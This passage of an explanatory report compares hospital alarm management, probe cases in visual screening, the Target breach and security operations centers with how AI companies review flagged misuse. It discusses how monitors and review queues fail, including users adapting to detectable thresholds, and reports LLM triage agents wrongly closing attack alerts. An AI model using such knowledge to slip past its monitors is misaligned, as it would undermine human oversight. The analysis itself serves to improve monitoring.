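The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that seldom matter. After one pediatric hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction warnings, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Removing warnings that pharmacists would have overridden anyway could produce this drop even if they responded to the rest exactly as before. If they accept 70 of 1,000 warnings, the override rate is 93%. If the hospital then removes 500 of the warnings they override, they accept 70 of 500, and the rate is 86%. Removing the warnings still saves time, but a better test is whether people accept more of the important ones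 that remain.

Hospitals can also adjust the limits that set off an alarm. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) includes a US study in which changing the heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% cut alarms that needed no action by 43%, without compromising patient safety. Hospitals also have to get staff to make such adjustments. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group did.

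Ranking alerts by severity lets a hospital interrupt doctors only for the worst errors. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) gives results for three severity levels at a specialty hospital. An "interception" in the paper means the system stopped a faulty prescription.

| Level | Alerts | Interceptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
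| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

The reminders made up 42% of the alerts and 1.3% of the interceptions, so the hospital could have dropped them with little harm, unless some of those 517 errors were serious. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the ranking. It does suggest that moving an alert to the lowest level has almost the same effect as switching it off. A company that labels a category of flags "low priority" should check whether anyone still acts on them.

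Delaying an alarm works when false alarms tend to end by themselves. An analysis of stored oxygen readings found that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could cut alarms by 70%, but it didn't examine patient outcomes. For ventricular tachycardia, Drew and colleagues calculated that a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept the ones that mattered. They considered 30 seconds too long because every episode that lasted that long was an emergency.

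*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence that alarm management makes patients safer. One German program reduced noise modestly, but the reduction had partly faded by the later follow-up.

### Filters that learn from overrides

AI could filter alerts more precisely by using the patient's history. The penicillin review describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads notes about which drugs a patient has reacted to or tolerated. In tests on synthetic patients, it had better precision and recall than conventional rules. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that ranked alerts and machine-learned suppression have both proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

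Some of these filters learn from each prescriber's past responses. If a tired doctor regularly dismisses a valid warning, the filter will learn to hide it, and the doctor will have no further chance to notice the mistake. AI companies could easily build the same flaw into a review queue. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct flags on its training environments, and a filter trained on those decisions would have suppressed similar flags. It is safer to train on cases that a second person has checked, and to keep showing reviewers a small random share of what the filter hides.

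### Planting known cases

Airport screeners in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the x-ray image of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones.

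In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary images raised the share of real Ts the students found, without increasing false alarms. The second experiment had two possible targets, T and O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, the students got no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. The students found 75.6% of real targets when planted ones were present and 68.0% when they weren't, but they didn't inspect more of each image before giving up. They looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. A company that plants only harassment cases therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting biological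 threats.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

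Planted cases also take up reading time. In the eye-tracking experiment, they made up a quarter of the images. If reviewers can read 500 cases a day from a longer queue and a quarter are planted, they read only 375 real ones. Even if their detection rate improved from 68.0% to 75.6%, they would find about 17% fewer harmful cases than with no planted cases. Planting on that scale makes sense only when reviewers can read the whole queue.

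A much smaller number of planted cases is enough to measure how well reviewers perform. With five a day, a team would have 100 results after 20 working days. If reviewers caught 80, their recall for that kind of case would probably lie between 71% and 87%. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no comparable figure for their human reviewers. The company would have to let everyone who could escalate a planted case check whether it is real, or a manager might report a fictional threat to the police.

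### From the bedside to the review queue

Reviewers of AI transcripts resemble baggage screeners and radiologists more than nurses. Bedside alarms interrupt nurses' other work, but reviewing transcripts is the reviewers' main task, so findings about interruptions may not apply. The prevalence effect probably does, since reviewers also look for rare cases among many harmless ones. Reading a long transcript differs from searching a picture, though, and a reviewer may give up by skimming the last 50 pages rather than by answering too soon.

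The larger difference is that clinicians can check an alert against independent sources more easily than reviewers can. When a monitor signals a stopped heart, the nurse can see within seconds that the patient is brushing his teeth. A prescriber often knows the patient and can ask a question. These checks explain why so many overrides are reasonable. A reviewer often sees only an excerpt and can't ask the user anything, so the same dismissal rate would be more worrying in a review queue than in a clinic.

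Nurses also learn whether an alarm was right, because a patient in danger will soon get worse in front of them. A reviewer who dismisses a dangerous conversation may never hear of it again. Each dismissal with no visible consequences can then strengthen the reviewer's belief that such flags are false, even when the dismissal was wrong. Companies could counter this by telling reviewers what happened later, for example when a dismissed account is flagged again or the police respond to a referral.

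Alarm delays transfer less well to AI monitoring. An arrhythmia that ends after five seconds has usually done no harm, but a chatbot's answer can't be taken back. Some users also adapt to any threshold they can detect, whereas patients don't try to keep their heart rate just below the alarm limit. Delaying a flag is safer when the system withholds the answer in the meantime, as OpenAI's newer safeguard does when it pauses a response for a second check.

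## The Target breach and the work of security operations centers

The closest existing equivalent to an AI company's misuse queue is the security operations center (SOC), where analysts watch a company's computers for intruders. Attacks are rare, harmless activity triggers most alerts, and attackers, unlike hospital patients, try to avoid detection. In 2013, intruders took data on about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, although its detection software had raised alerts about the intrusion.

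### From log entries to incidents

A SOC typically has two to ten staff and often runs around the clock (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*). Its main program collects logs from firewalls, laptops and servers, along with alerts from detectors such as antivirus software. It adds facts from other records, such as who owns a machine, and passes suspicious activity to an analyst, who closes the case or escalates it.

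A single attack can set off many alerts, so the software groups related ones into an incident. The simplest method groups all alerts within a fixed interval. For example, *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026) describes software that lists the types of alert from each machine over 120 seconds. Commercial products use more information. Microsoft's Defender groups alerts that share a user, device or file, occur close together, or follow a known attack sequence, but Microsoft doesn't publish the exact criteria.

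Grouping alerts can reveal an attack that no single alert would. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) gives the example of repeated password guesses against an account, which matter much more if the same user then logs in from a suspicious location.

### How a wrong grouping hides an attack

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested grouping in a simulated company with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. In one version of the system, each person or device has a risk score r, and a new signal of weight w raises it to

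1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

The score halves every six hours, and the system raises an alert when it reaches 0.7. Suppose an attack produces one signal of weight 0.5 from a laptop and another from its owner's account. If the system links the laptop to the account and the signals arrive minutes apart, the score is 0.75 and an analyst gets an alert. If the device list is missing, the laptop and the account each stay at 0.5 and no analyst gets an alert. If the second signal arrives six hours late, the score reaches only 0.625.

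With the same signals and a limit of ten false alarms a day, following such links raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems. The simulation favors this method because every system in it keeps complete logs.

Time limits are hard to set. The software in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) closed each group after 15 minutes, so it split an attack with a 20-minute pause into two unrelated incidents. It reconstructed both halves correctly but never connected them. A longer limit would still split attacks with longer pauses, and it would let more harmless activity accumulate. When Canale raised the half-life of risk scores from one hour to 24 hours, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

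Grouping too many alerts together can also hide an attack. If hundreds of people use one server, the software may put a real intrusion into an incident full of harmless alerts, and an analyst who recognizes the harmless ones may close the whole incident. Defender limits this by not merging incidents if the result would involve more than 50 users, devices or other entities.

It also won't merge a new incident with a closed one, so if an analyst wrongly dismisses the start of an attack, the next analyst may see the rest as a new case. By default, Microsoft's queue shows only the past week's incidents, so an incident that nobody opens drops out of view after that.

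An AI company faces the same choices when it groups flags by account. OpenAI failed to link the Tumbler Ridge shooter's two accounts, which split one person's history between them.

### Target's alerts

The best public reconstruction of the breach is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff compiled it from press reports, expert analyses and testimony, so its findings are only as reliable as those sources.

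| Date in 2013 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Intruders enter the network with a refrigeration contractor's login | Target's testimony |
| November 15–28 | They put card-stealing software on a few cash registers | Unnamed investigators |
| About November 28 | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behavior on a server | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| November 30 | They install software to move the data out, and a detector made by FireEye raises alerts | Dell's analysis for the installation; Businessweek for the alerts |
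| December 2 | Card data starts to leave the network | Seculert, a security company |
| Around midnight, December 2–3 | They update the software twice, and FireEye raises more alerts | As for November 30 |
| December 12 | The Justice Department warns Target | Target's testimony |
| December 15 | Target removes the malware from nearly all registers | Target's testimony |

For the Businessweek article, *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers*, Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight other people with knowledge of the breach. The staff analysis does not identify any of these people. According to the article, a team in Bangalore received the FireEye alert and passed it to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, where "nothing happened".

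Target described the same step differently. According to Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, a spokeswoman said that a small amount of the intruders' activity had reached the security team, which evaluated it and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". She added that the company was investigating whether a different judgment would have changed the outcome.

Both accounts could be true if someone in Minneapolis looked at the alerts and closed them. But Target didn't specify which activity its team had evaluated, so some alerts may have gone unread. More staff would help if alerts went unread, while better information in each alert would help if analysts wrongly dismissed them.

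A heavy workload may explain less of the failure than one would expect. John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, testified in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 113-531* that software reduced more than a billion logged events a day to a few hundred, and that analysts opened dozens of cases from those. If the intruders' activity was among those few hundred events, the software had already done the hardest part of the filtering.

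The FireEye alert reportedly carried only the generic name "malware.binary". The software had also decoded the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data, which was much more alarming. The committee staff thought analysts might have taken the alert for a false alarm if the system raised many like it. Symantec's software had flagged the same server about two days earlier, but it isn't clear whether anyone at Target connected the two warnings. Software that grouped alerts by machine would have missed the connection if it only grouped alerts raised within a day of each other.

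FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target hadn't allowed this. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) write in *99% False Positives* that this choice is common because SOCs don't trust detectors enough to let them disrupt the business. A mistaken deletion during the Thanksgiving weekend could have been expensive. As a middle course, Target could have blocked the server's outgoing connections until a person had looked at the alert.

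Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, blamed Target's response to the alerts and quoted Businessweek's claim that they all came before any card data left the network. The claim fits the November 30 alerts, but the later ones may have come after the transfers began, since the staff analysis dates the first transfers to December 2 and the updates to around midnight that night.

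A more serious allegation is that Target ignored warnings from November 24 onward and delayed its response because of the Cyber Monday sales. NAFCU, a credit union association then lobbying for stricter security rules for retailers, repeated this claim from a trade newspaper's report about a document. The allegation is therefore much weaker evidence than Target's own admission.

After the breach, Target divided its network more strictly, limited which programs could run on its registers and required a second login step in more places. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't help an analyst recognize one. Mulligan said the company was also reviewing its security staff and organization.

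### False alarms and harmless true ones

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven centers. The "99%" in their title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives, not a measurement. Most of these false positives were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", where the detector correctly finds what it was built to find but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has chosen to keep.

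An alert is technically false if the detector reports something that isn't there. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", whose name is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss this under benign triggers because the rule did match the words it was written to detect, but the fix is to write a better rule, as for any false alarm.

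Better rules do little about benign triggers. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks, 90 are technically false and 900 are benign triggers. Perfecting the detector removes the 90 and raises precision from 1% to 1.1%. Adding information about which activities are legitimate could remove the 900 and raise precision to 10%. This information often exists but doesn't reach the SOC. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

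Exceptions for legitimate activity can hide attacks, because an intruder may use the same machine in the same way. In Canale's simulation, adding exceptions for particular users and machines cut the false alarms from a set of rules from 4,310 a day to 62, but also reduced recall from 69% to 60%. Such exceptions are usually worthwhile, but a company should know which attacks its rules no longer detect.

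The distinction also applies to AI misuse. A violence classifier that flags a crime novel has correctly detected violence, so improving its recognition of violent text won't remove the flag. The reviewer needs evidence that the text is fiction.

### Right decisions for unclear reasons

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 analysts on six cases from their own security operations center. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. They decided correctly in 60 of 72 instances, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those decisions. For the two cases that were real threats, they got 19 of 24 decisions right and four wrong, and left one blank.

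All 12 participants recognized a routine security scan, and eight explained it properly, because the company's equipment database listed the machine as a scanner. In another case, 11 correctly dismissed alerts about a developer's activity, but only one could explain why. Several participants complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the database.

If an analyst correctly dismisses an alert but records only "looks normal", the next analyst can't check whether the reason still holds. The accuracy figure may be too favorable, since a third of the cases were real threats and people miss more threats when threats are rare. Six cases from one center can't establish a general error rate.

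### AI models that sort the queue

AI models can now do much of this sorting, but the results depend heavily on the surrounding system. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of which came from an attack. The model had to search the logs for evidence before closing or escalating each alert.

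The researchers tried five ways of organizing the work, from a single quick pass to repeated searches and self-review. The quick pass did best, but it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Self-review made the results worse. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

All five methods missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about nine in common. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would have caught the other 199 but also produced 143 false alarms.

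A redesigned system missed only 3.1% while escalating 18.4% of all alerts. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges that proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The third agent corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones.

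The test alerts had little variety, however. Two kinds of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated only those two kinds would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts without a false alarm, slightly better than the redesigned system, though someone could write that rule only after seeing which alerts were attacks. The researchers also redesigned the system after studying failures on these same alerts.

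Models do better when someone has already selected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly. On a second set, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught four of five attacks. Both models are newer than GPT-4.1, so the selected evidence explains only part of the difference.

Canale measured how many whole attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue, which matters more than the number of alerts closed.

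| Simulated system | Attacks that reached analysts | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Basic grouping, no AI sorting | 53% | 32.7 |
| Basic grouping, all alerts sorted by Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 |
| Better rules and linked grouping, no AI sorting | 61% | 17.8 |
| Better rules and linked grouping, limited sorting by Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 |

The first two rows come from a single run with 73 attacks, and the last two from three runs with 209 attacks. In the last system, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was highly confident. Most of the improvement over the second row came from the better rules and grouping rather than from the limits on the model. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but linked grouping had raised several alerts for each attack, and at least one alert per attack always stayed open.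 In three further runs, the model closed every alert for four attacks.

### Repeating the detectors' mistakes

A sorting model may repeat the mistakes of the detectors that filled its queue, partly because the same gap in a company's records can weaken both. In Canale's tests, removing the device list increased false alarms from the grouping software by 64%. Without the tables that link devices, people and services, a smaller Gemini model that sorted the alerts passed 21% of attacks on to analysts, down from 30%.

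The models Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated a lack of records as a sign that nothing was wrong. With the repeated-search method, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned records. If a company doesn't log a system, its detectors have little to flag there, and the sorting model may take an empty search as evidence that nothing happened. The redesigned system avoids this by treating an empty search as a possible gap in the investigation.

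Another cause is that different layers are tuned or trained on the same types of attack. Canale tuned the detection rules on some types and then tested the last system in the table on others. It detected 88% of the familiar attacks but only 17% of the new ones. A small sorting model trained only on the familiar types wrongly closed 11% of alerts for familiar attacks and 36% of alerts for new ones. Further training with rewards for correct decisions raised the 36% to between 43% and 86%, possibly because the rewards encouraged closing doubtful alerts.

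Some attacks never raise an alert, so analysts have to search the logs for them, which SOCs call threat hunting. Using AI to sort alerts could give analysts time for this, if the company doesn't cut staff instead.
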